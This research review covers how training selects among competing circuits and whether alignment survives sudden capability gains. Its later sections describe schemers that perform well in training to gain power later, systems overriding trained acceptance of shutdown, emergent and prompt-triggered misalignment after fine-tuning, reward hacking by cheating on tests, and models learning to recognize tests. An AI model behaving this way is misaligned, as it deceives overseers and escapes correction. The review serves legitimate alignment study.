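Candidate circuits that exist side by side are easiest to see in networks that learn modular addition. These networks represent each number as angles on several circles, with a different frequency for each circle. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines why a network ends up with some frequencies and not others.

Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of 128 initially random values. A random list contains a faint trace of every possible dial. During training, three to five of these traces grow into clear circles, and the rest fade almost to nothing. Ding and colleagues also froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers to add modulo 59. The test loss was much lower when the embeddings had more than 59 dimensions, which suggests usable circles were available from the start. This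 network therefore meets the condition that several candidates be present at once.

The starting point strongly affected which circles survived. Across ten random embeddings, with 50 runs each, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. The researchers then altered the strength of one frequency before training. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker.

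Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used initial strength and early growth predicted which frequencies survived with 83.8 percent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because most frequencies don't survive. If four of the 29 frequencies available modulo 59 survive, predicting that none will is right 86 percent of the time.

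This result doesn't settle whether gradient descent meets the condition that success should matter more than the start, because the frequencies are equivalent ways to solve the same problem and differ little in quality. In natural selection, too, chance and initial numbers determine which of several equally fit types survives. The experiment shows how training settles on one of several equally good circuits, but not whether a strong start would protect a worse circuit from a better one.

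The circles also depended on one another. With only one circle left, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Ding and colleagues tried to model the circles' growth with equations from ecology, in which the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. These equations had so many adjustable terms that they overfitted. A simpler linear equation fitted well, with some pairs of circles helping each other and others competing. This result supports the idea that the parts interact, but it is not evidence for the replicator equation, which contains a product.

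Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) describe competing circuits of clearly unequal quality in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on strings of 40 values, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network had to discover. The network fitted its 1,000 training examples early, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until much later, when it jumped to 100 percent.

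To find out which neurons the network's answers depended on, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the answers changed. Before the jump, the answers depended on a large share of the neurons. After it, six neurons were enough in three runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons were about as large on average as those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the others slowly shrank.

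Success seems to have mattered more than initial strength in this takeover, at least if the size of a neuron's weights is the right measure of strength. The winners may have had some other early advantage, such as weights that already pointed in a useful direction. The researchers also identified the winning neurons from the finished network, so the comparison does not show that anyone could have picked them out at the start.

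The losing circuit also did more than memorize. In a separate experiment with transformers, the network trained on addition did better than chance on unseen questions before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test questions that someone could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the swapped question in the training set. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition before it learned to add. Dividing a network into two competing circuits is therefore a simplification, even in an experiment this small.

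The ungrokking experiment by Varma and colleagues is the best evidence that a circuit's success can matter more than the network's starting point. Their networks started with a complete general circuit and went back to memorizing when a smaller training set made memorizing more efficient. Together, these experiments satisfy the three conditions in particular cases, but none tests all three well.

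### Competing strategies under a smooth loss

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found competition between algorithms inside a network that the training loss did not reveal. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Each sequence came from a single chain, and the network had to predict the next symbol from the earlier ones in the sequence.

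There are at least four ways to do this:

| | Use tables memorized in training | Use only the sequence in view |
|---|---|---|
| Count single symbols | Find the training chains whose symbols occur about as often | Predict each symbol as often as it has appeared |
| Count pairs of symbols | Find the training chains with similar transitions | Estimate the transitions from the sequence itself |

The method at the bottom left works best on chains from the training set because it identifies the right table quickly. For new chains, the method at the bottom right works best because it doesn't require the table to be familiar.

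At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues looked for the mixture of the four methods that came closest to the network's predictions:

network's prediction ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

Here p₁ to p₄ are the predictions of the four methods, and the weights w are shares that add up to 1. The fit was almost perfect throughout, so the weights showed how much each method contributed as training went on.

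With 64 training chains, the network moved from counting single symbols in the sequence to counting pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted to the memorized tables, which gave better predictions on the training chains. Its performance on new chains first improved and then got worse. In another setup, with 128 chains, performance on the training chains improved smoothly while the weights showed one method replacing another. When the network began to count pairs, its performance changed sharply on new chains but only slightly on the training chains.

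In this setup, how well the network generalized could change suddenly even while the training loss was smooth. Someone who knew which methods to look for could still see the change. The researchers predicted the network's performance on new chains from weights they had measured only on familiar ones.

Which method prevailed depended on the width of the network's embeddings and the number of symbols in the chains. A network with embeddings four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before the general method of counting pairs appeared. The researchers infer that extra width makes the memorizing methods faster to learn. When the chains had only two symbols instead of ten, memorizing was so easy that the general method almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

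The four methods describe the network's output, so a good fit does not prove that the network contains four separate circuits. The researchers found some evidence inside the network, which they call preliminary. They could reconstruct the memorized tables from its neurons when the weights pointed to memorization, but not when the weights pointed to the general method of counting pairs.

### Loss against complexity

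The general method appeared first even though the memorizing one eventually achieved a lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this order with Bayesian statistics, in which each hypothesis starts with a prior probability that rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. In this account, the hypotheses are the methods a model could use, and complex methods start with a lower prior.

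One of their tasks involves imaginary urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. The network is given balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. A memorizing strategy identifies which training urn the balls most likely came from. A generalizing strategy estimates the mixture from the balls drawn so far. The network behaved like the memorizing strategy when trained on few urns and like the generalizing strategy when trained on many. For numbers in between, it generalized first and memorized later.

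Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's predictions as an average of the two strategies, weighted by each strategy's probability. Their formula has three adjustable parameters and doesn't use the networks' weights. It matched transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, in the urn task and two others. They also used it to make a new prediction, which they confirmed, that the time before memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks.

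Bayesian updating is closely related to selection. Each new example multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. If one hypothesis has a loss that is lower by r per example, its odds grow by a factor of e^r with each example, and its probability follows the replicator equation. Suppose the odds against memorization start at a million to one because it is complex, but its loss is lower by 0.01 per example. Its probability reaches 10 percent after about 1,160 examples and 90 percent about 440 examples later.

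On this account, the memorizer is at a disadvantage because of its complexity, not because of chance differences in initialization, so repeated runs should go through the same sequence. This explanation fits tasks like these better than it fits the choice between equivalent dials in modular addition.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more exact account of complexity. In this account, a solution is less complex the more its parameters can vary without raising the loss much. For example, with a single parameter θ, a loss of θ² stays below 0.0001 over a range of width 0.02, while a loss of θ⁴ does so over a range of width 0.2. The θ⁴ solution is therefore less complex.

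In general, the volume of parameters whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It is ½ for θ² and ¼ for θ⁴, and a lower value means a simpler solution. After n examples, a Bayesian compares solutions by their free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. The probability of a solution is proportional to e^(−F). The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so simple solutions tend to win with few examples and accurate ones with many.

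The switch between them can be abrupt. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. By this formula, they are equally probable after about 19,800 examples. Around that point, the probability of the more accurate solution rises from 10 to 90 percent within about 490 examples, or 2.5 percent of the data so far, even though neither solution changes.

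Whether this describes a real training run depends on whether SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The n in the formula is the number of examples, not training steps. Bayesian inference also compares all parameter settings at once, however far apart they are, while SGD has to move from one to another and may have to cross a region of high loss on the way.

The mutation method of Whitelam and colleagues accepts or rejects changes by a rule that is also a standard way to draw Bayesian samples. After enough time, which may be far longer than any real run, the chance of finding the network at any given setting is proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the loss at that setting and β is a constant. This holds wherever the network started, because each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse and the acceptance test favours lower losses in the right proportion.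 SGD has no such test, and its noise depends on which examples are in each batch, so it isn't guaranteed to produce the same result.

Wurgaft and colleagues show that a network's behaviour can closely follow a Bayesian formula on artificial tasks, even if SGD is not a Bayesian sampler in general. This is evidence for the trade-off between loss and complexity, but much weaker evidence that training will reach the solution with the lowest free energy when that solution is far away.

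### Where the path still matters

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, applies the idea of selection to the motives of AI systems. In its behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern is a computation that influences what a system does, such as a goal or a habit. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen the pattern. This is compatible with Turner's view that reward reshapes a system, since the pattern need not involve any desire for reward.

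Such a model is most informative about patterns that lead to different behaviour in training. If two patterns produce exactly the same behaviour and take the same network resources to maintain, neither has an advantage, so r in the replicator equation is zero and x stays at its starting value. Their relative influence would depend on simplicity, chance, or which one formed first.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that the order of events in training doesn't matter if SGD can always find a route to the kind of model it favours, because enough training will then lead there. If SGD can't always find one, a model that forms early may shape everything after it. He assumes this second case for much of his argument but does not claim to have established it.

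Carlsmith's main concern is a schemer, a system that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. One proposed route starts with a system that wants to get gold coins within a single training episode. Removing the time limit from this goal might give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith points out that SGD has to get from one goal to the other through tiny changes, each of which the gradient must favour. Partly removing the time limit might bring no extra reward, in which case the gradient would not lead towards the schemer, however well the finished schemer would score.

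He considers this objection fairly strong but not decisive. A network has so many parameters that a gradual route might exist even if nobody can picture it. A very large number of long-term goals could also motivate scheming, so one of them might be close to wherever the system already is.

A process that chose the best model overall could compare the two goals directly, so it would not face this problem. This is the difference between steering and selection that remains after the comparison with the replicator equation. Steering restricts which circuits can become dominant, but not how quickly they do.

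It is difficult to show that a particular run missed a better solution. The networks of Merrill and colleagues always ended up with six or eight neurons, although a network with four can solve the same task. The four-neuron solution may not be better under weight decay, however, because weight decay penalizes large weights rather than the number of neurons.

The BERT experiments of Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence, since a model that had first learned a competing way to use context never showed the sudden rise in grammatical attention. In ungrokking, by contrast, a network lost a complete, working circuit because a more efficient one was available. An early circuit can therefore prevent a later one from forming in some networks and be replaced by it in others, and no current theory predicts which will happen in a large language model.

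## Whether alignment carries over when capability jumps

It is uncertain which circuits survive training, and so also whether the mechanisms that make a system behave as its developers intend would survive. A sudden gain in capability is a sharp left turn only if these mechanisms do not survive it. Both sides have argued about whether they would survive mostly from general principles. In some experiments, a model's alignment has changed quickly during training, but the circumstances were very different from those Soares describes.

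### A goal that capability does not determine

In Soares's picture, many kinds of training pull a system toward the same good reasoning, but this "attractor well" does not determine the goal that the reasoning serves. A system can use the same knowledge of biology to cure a disease or to cause one.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in a passage Byrnes quotes in his review, explains why training should correct beliefs more reliably than goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent then corrects the belief. A goal that matches the developers' wishes only in training situations causes no errors there, so gradient descent doesn't correct it.

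Suppose s stands for a system's skill and g for its goal, so that the training loss is L(s, g). If all the goals it might have lead to the same behaviour in training, then

∂L/∂g = 0

and gradient descent improves s while exerting no pull on g. This explains how a system could finish training with the wrong goal. But it does not explain why a system with the right goal would lose it, because a parameter with no gradient tends to stay where it is. For alignment to fail when capabilities jump, something must change the goal or reveal that it was never the right one.

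Soares argues that better reasoning undermines habits the developers trained in. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody shuts the system down. Once the system can infer this, it has a reason to override its trained willingness to accept shutdown. This argument assumes that the willingness was only a habit and that the system's real goal was something else. If the system's goal were to keep its developers in control, better reasoning would help it do so.

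*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that training may push a system's goal in the wrong direction rather than leave it unconstrained. A system with something like human empathy might spend some effort wondering whether it should be solving ten million calculus problems in a row. A system with a stranger goal that lets it concentrate would score better. Human raters may also reward agreeableness more than sincerity. In these cases the loss depends on the goal (∂L/∂g is not zero), and a system that truly shared its developers' values would score worse than one that did not. The essay predicts that this will get worse as training tasks become longer and leave systems more freedom, because developers will find it harder to tell in advance which goals score best.

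The essay also argues that a capable system repairs flaws in its skills but not in its values. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it designs a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other, and it can trace the error and learn to ignore the rule. Now suppose the model has learned to value both being nice and making people dependent on it. If it notices the second desire, it will judge that desire by all its current desires, including the one being judged. It might drop the desire for dependence, the desire to be nice, or neither. The essay concedes that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire firmly enough to override the others.

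These are thought experiments, so they show how alignment could fail, not how often it does. They also depend heavily on whether the system wants to be corrected. A system that reliably wants correction would have a reason to repair its values, much as it repairs its arithmetic.

### A switch to a coherent agent

The reader's review appended to Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes how gradient descent itself could replace a system's goals. Early in training, the network is a loose collection of rules of thumb that roughly pursues some goals, but a single coherent agent would perform better. Gradient descent might strengthen such an agent even while the loose collection still produces most of the network's behaviour, as it strengthens the general circuit in grokking, and at some point the network would switch over to the agent.

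According to the reviewer, the old goals have no influence on the new ones. The coherent agent stores its goals differently from the loose collection, so the gradient points toward greater coherence but not toward keeping the goals the same. The reviewer also describes a more gradual version, in which one component is slightly better than the others at planning or understanding its situation. Each update makes the whole system a little more like that component, until the system has that component's goals. This is the takeover described by the replicator equation, except that the competing parts have goals. The reviewer says they have not worked on the problem and do not understand it well.

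Both versions require a network to store its goals separately from its skills, or at least to be able to build new skills without reusing its old goals. Grokking on modular addition shows how this could happen and what would limit its effects. The trigonometric circuit took nothing from the memorized answers, yet it gave the same answers to every training question because the loss required them. A new agent would likewise have to behave well wherever training rewarded good behaviour. Its new goals would show only in situations that training had not covered. A sharp left turn takes place in exactly those situations, so this limit offers little reassurance.

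The premise could easily be false. In Alex Turner's account of reinforcement learning, updates build most readily on concepts the network already has. If the loose collection already contains a usable representation of what the user wants, training may reach a planner that uses this representation much more easily than one that builds a goal from nothing. The old goal would then carry over. We cannot tell from the grokking experiments which possibility is right, because a network that adds numbers has no goals.

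### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to score answers as people would, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. The conjecture is that the reward model usually generalizes better than the main model.

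Millidge thinks this reflects a general fact, that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can get it. A reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger one, and developers have not needed to put much effort into it. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly discuss their values.

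He adds that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when trying to achieve them. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but no such simple rule works when the system is unsure how to achieve something, because it must explore to succeed.

Byrnes illustrates this side of the debate with his own opposition to engineered plagues, which he does not know how to make. If developers can give a system preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do.

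Much of Millidge's evidence is about whether a system knows human values, while Soares's argument is about whether it is motivated by them. A system can know exactly what people want and pursue something else, so Soares does not count it as good news that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expects scores on such tests to keep improving before a sharp left turn and to create a false sense of security. Millidge partly anticipates this objection, saying he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits rather than explicitly planning toward a given goal.

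He also warns that a reward model can have weaknesses, which a system may find if it optimizes directly against the reward model. A simple calculation shows why this gets worse as capability grows. Suppose a system chooses among plans that are all equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one the reward model overrates the most:

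| Plans considered | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but a more thorough search finds larger mistakes in it. So even though judging is easier than acting, a fixed judge may not keep a stronger system aligned. A judge might do so if it improved along with the system, or if the system avoided plans the judge was uncertain about.

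Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues from the record of AI development rather than from a principle. He compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent capability advances and expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any technique. For example, he expects methods for training on human feedback to work much as before under the better rules developers found for dividing computing power between model size and training data. A new architecture might require new settings, but he thinks ordinary engineering can deal with that. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He also proposes an experiment: pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, and measure whether the advance weakens the technique.

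Developers made the advances on Pope's list deliberately between runs, so they had time to test the old alignment techniques and adjust them. When an ability appears in the middle of a run, they don't have that time unless they are watching for it, which makes his list weaker evidence about that case.

He is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since most of a language model's values come from its data and the feedback could shift those values away from human ones. But he considers the risk manageable. He argues that any given part of the training data is unlikely to interfere catastrophically with alignment, because otherwise current techniques would not work on models trained on so much of the internet. The experiments on emergent misalignment, described below, give some reason to doubt this argument.

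### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of human supervision. A firm motivation to be helpful can guide a system through many new situations, as Millidge and Pope expect. The pessimists ask whether that motivation would survive if the system worked alone for a long time, generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Each discovery would give it new options and new ways of thinking, taking it further from its training conditions.

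To show what this could do, Byrnes tells a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a learning algorithm and drives such as hunger and pain, tests them in Africa until they reproduce successfully, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives still work as she designed them, but humans have learned to satisfy them in ways she did not foresee. Others have replied that Ev should be fairly satisfied, since humans have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes answers that her satisfaction depends on what she wanted, which the story leaves open, and that he is claiming only that she would be surprised.

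Unlike Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years, developers can stay involved. Byrnes agrees that close supervision makes a considerable difference. If people take part in every round of discovery, they can clarify what they want as new options appear. People use current models this way, and he thinks much of the optimism comes from that. But he expects developers eventually to build systems that go through the whole cycle of discovery alone, because a system that needs constant help cannot, for instance, run a company.

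He is unsure whether a system could apply this kind of creativity to a technical problem without also applying it to its own motives. Developers could try to make a good outcome the system's explicit goal, something Ev never managed to do with reproduction, but there is no precedent for how such a goal would hold up as the system's understanding of the world repeatedly changed. He considers the situation neither fine by default nor hopeless, but leans toward pessimism.

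In the discussion under the review, Burget pointed out that developers give language models a far more detailed specification than Ev gave humans, including millions of personal anecdotes, court decisions and works of philosophy, as well as written rules of conduct. He also argued that if each model is only 10 percent more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one will probably work on the next. His optimism therefore depends on gradual progress. Byrnes replied that nobody can test the question on current models, because the transition Byrnes has in mind has not happened yet.

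Byrnes's distinction explains the disagreement well, but it places the danger after the training run. In his account, the goals and the learning algorithm stay fixed, and the danger comes from what the system later learns. An abrupt gain during gradient descent would matter mainly if it gave the system the ability to learn in this way.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on matched secure code did not have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that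 the best-known results come from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on those questions, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to a network that would produce the effect. (Edward Turner is not the Alex Turner who wrote about reward.) They left the original parameters fixed and trained only a small addition, called a rank-1 adapter. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, then with the adapter it computes

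Wx + c(a · x)b

Training adjusts only a and b, which are lists of numbers, while c is a fixed scale. The adapter adds direction b to the output in proportion to how far the input points in direction a. Training this adapter was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that models of several families and sizes learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps.

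This result partly supports the premise that a network stores goals apart from skills. If one added direction can change how a model behaves toward people across many subjects, its disposition must be at least partly separable from its knowledge of those subjects. But fine-tuning seems to amplify something the model already contains. Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to internal features that represent misaligned characters, and Giordani and colleagues found that misaligned models and their base models share a single direction related to alignment. These findings fit the view that new behaviour develops from existing behaviour, unlike the scenario in *Sharp Left Turn*, where the new agent's goals form independently.

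### How sudden and how robust the change is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the adapter experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, using examples of risky financial advice. To look for a transition inside the adapter, they followed the path of its parameters v and computed

cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

which compares the direction in which training is going with the direction it came from. A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

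The researchers found a spike at about step 200 of a phase of roughly 700 steps. When they then trained the model on safe advice and again on risky advice, the spike did not return, even though the behaviour could change again. They conclude that the internal transition does not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. A sharp turn in the parameters may therefore reflect how a new adapter starts learning rather than the moment when alignment fails.

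Part of the apparent suddenness could also come from scoring. Rao and colleagues, following the earlier work, counted an answer as misaligned if another language model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Suppose alignment ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls steadily from 75 to 60, then to 45, then to 30. The share of answers below the cut-off would rise from 0.1 percent to 2, 16 and 50 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work which found that misalignment scores for the same answers changed substantially with a different judge or cut-off, and that these scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

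The scoring does not explain every case. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided a cut-off by averaging ratings from 0 to 10 over 720 answers per model. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the difference in average rating between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By that step the model had learned 93 percent of what it would learn about writing insecure code.

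In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without a statistically significant effect ranged from step 8 to step 36. By then the models had done, on average, 93 percent of their learning on the task. Misalignment therefore appeared after the models had learned most of the new skill. The skill was also narrow, and these models could already program.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports smoother changes. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell. The rise could still have been quick when measured in training steps.

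Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the phenomenon in GPT-4o, but only 2 of their 12 open models showed it with both random seeds, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment, although they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. If the link with size holds, testing alignment on small models first could miss problems that appear in larger ones.

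The results are mixed for Pope's argument about training data. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of one bad habit can damage its behaviour in unrelated areas, which shows that some data interferes badly with alignment. But these examples were chosen for the purpose and made up all of the fine-tuning data, unlike text that makes up only a small part of the internet.

### What the mitigations do

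Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early prevented the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. In the other two, preventing it meant losing 13 and 25 percent. They could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3 percent of the normal value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task performance. So smaller steps helped here, at least when the amount of data stayed the same.

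A different approach is to constrain the internal features associated with misalignment during fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that this worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment came back when training continued, apparently through a mechanism the constraints didn't cover.

Standard tests can overstate how well adding harmless examples prevents misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, so that it resembled the insecure training examples. Under that instruction, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 percent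 insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time.

The same pattern appeared with recipes. A model trained on a mixture in which one recipe in five was a poisonous fish dish behaved well when asked what to do on a boring road trip, but about 9 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a boring fishing trip. It scored as well on a test of truthfulness as it had before fine-tuning, so a general loss of ability does not explain the result.

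When a model was trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the problem also remained when the prompt contained hints of code. These experiments are small and artificial, but they show how a model's alignment can look restored on the usual tests and still fail in situations that resemble its bad training. This is a modest version of the failure in Soares's story about OpenMind.

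### Misalignment from learning to cheat

Researchers supply the bad examples in emergent misalignment experiments, but a model can also discover bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, it earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend, such as by tricking the tests that check its code. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in a study published by Anthropic in November 2025, found that measures of misalignment rose as a model learned to cheat on its training tasks. This is closer to a sharp left turn than the insecure-code experiments are, because the model became less aligned in the same run in which it gained an ability.

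Like any other rewarded behaviour, cheating can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If cheating causes general misalignment, the misalignment will rise just as fast. This could happen without a general leap in intelligence, because only one narrow behaviour has to become common.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the model with human feedback, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, it remained misaligned in some contexts. Another mitigation, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is allowed on these tasks. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

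Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in fine-tuning experiments. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so inoculation prompting may work better there than in most of these tests. The method did not remove the problem completely in any of the settings they describe.

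Evidence from other models is mixed. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks and found that it led to broader misalignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable, which seems too strong for models of that size.

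None of these experiments shows a broad jump in capability together with a loss of alignment. In the insecure-code experiments, alignment failed without any general gain in ability. In Anthropic's experiments, the model's gain was in skill at cheating. The experiments do show that alignment can fail broadly within a small number of updates, so small gradient steps don't guarantee that alignment will be preserved, just as they don't guarantee that capabilities will grow gradually.

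### Alignment training before reinforcement learning

If later training can undo alignment, developers might try to instil it earlier. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, and found that the models tended to behave like the systems in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether this effect lasts through the training that makes a model good at reasoning.

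The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They fine-tuned one copy on documents in which AI systems chose the aligned action, and another on documents in which they chose the misaligned one. Each set had 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens. The researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A third copy skipped it. All three then went through the same reasoning training in mathematics, programming and related questions, with no safety training. The three models ended with similar scores on science and programming tests, so differences in ability should not distort the comparison.

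On multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. On seven conversation tests, which covered behaviors such as deception and blackmail, neither of these copies did consistently better than the other, and both did at least as well as the copy with no midtraining. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

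These results partly support both sides. The alignment from midtraining was shallow in roughly Soares's sense, since it weakened as the tests became less like the training documents. But training for capability did not generally damage alignment. Scores on every conversation test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even though it did not reward good conduct as such.

OpenAI describes the work as preliminary. Other kinds of document might have a more lasting effect, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents about alignment might have a greater effect if they were introduced earlier, during pretraining. The researchers also warn that midtraining might make a model better at recognizing tests rather than better aligned. In that case, even the higher scores would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested.

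## Detecting a transition while training is still running

If alignment fails during a jump, the damage depends partly on how soon developers notice. The fourth claim of the steering argument is that small updates give developers time to see an unwanted change coming and correct it. Whether they have that time depends on how long the change takes compared with the interval between tests, and on whether the tests measure what is changing.

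### How often developers would have to test

The output of the two-layer linear network took about 2,200 steps to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its target. If a rise lasts R steps and developers test every D steps, an average of R/D tests fall within it. Testing every 500 steps would put an average of 4.4 tests within this rise, and always at least four. If developers tested only every 5,000 steps, the average would be 0.44, with a 56 percent chance that no test falls within the rise.

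Developers can also space their tests by computing power. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Within a single run, that could mean testing at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. The table gives the average number of tests that would fall inside three of the rises described earlier:

| Rise | Every 500 steps | Every 5,000 steps | At every doubling |
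|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network, steps 5,800 to 8,000 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Three-layer linear network, steps 98,000 to 100,000 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| BERT's loss, steps 20,000 to 30,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.58 |

Testing each time the token count doubles works acceptably for early changes. Induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a single doubling, so about one test would fall in that window. But the gaps grow as the run continues, so a short rise late in training would almost certainly fall between two tests.

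If tests are evenly spaced, getting m of them inside a rise that takes up a fraction f of the run requires about m/f tests in total. For example, getting four tests inside a rise that lasts 2 percent of the run requires about 200 tests. If the rise lasts only 0.02 percent of the run, as in the most extreme of the linear networks, it requires about 20,000.

Developers also need time to react. Suppose training continues for T steps while they run a test and study the results. In the worst case, the rise begins just after a test, which leaves

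R − D − T

steps before it ends. With R = 2,200, D = 500 and T = 1,000, they have 700 steps left. With D = 1,000 and T = 1,500, the rise is over before they know about it. They could pause the run during each test, but then expensive hardware sits idle.

A more sensitive test also gives earlier warning. During its plateau, the two-layer network's output grows by about 0.2 percent per step, so a test that can detect a signal ten times weaker gives about 1,150 more steps of warning. The gain is much larger in the simplified model of reinforcement learning, where the success rate takes 1,000 units of time to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 10 percent, but only 95 units to get there from 1 in 100. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, developers need about 3,000 attempts at the lower rate and 300 at the higher one. Ten times as many attempts therefore give about 900 more units of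 warning before a rise that lasts only 27 units. This works only if the developers already know which task to sample.

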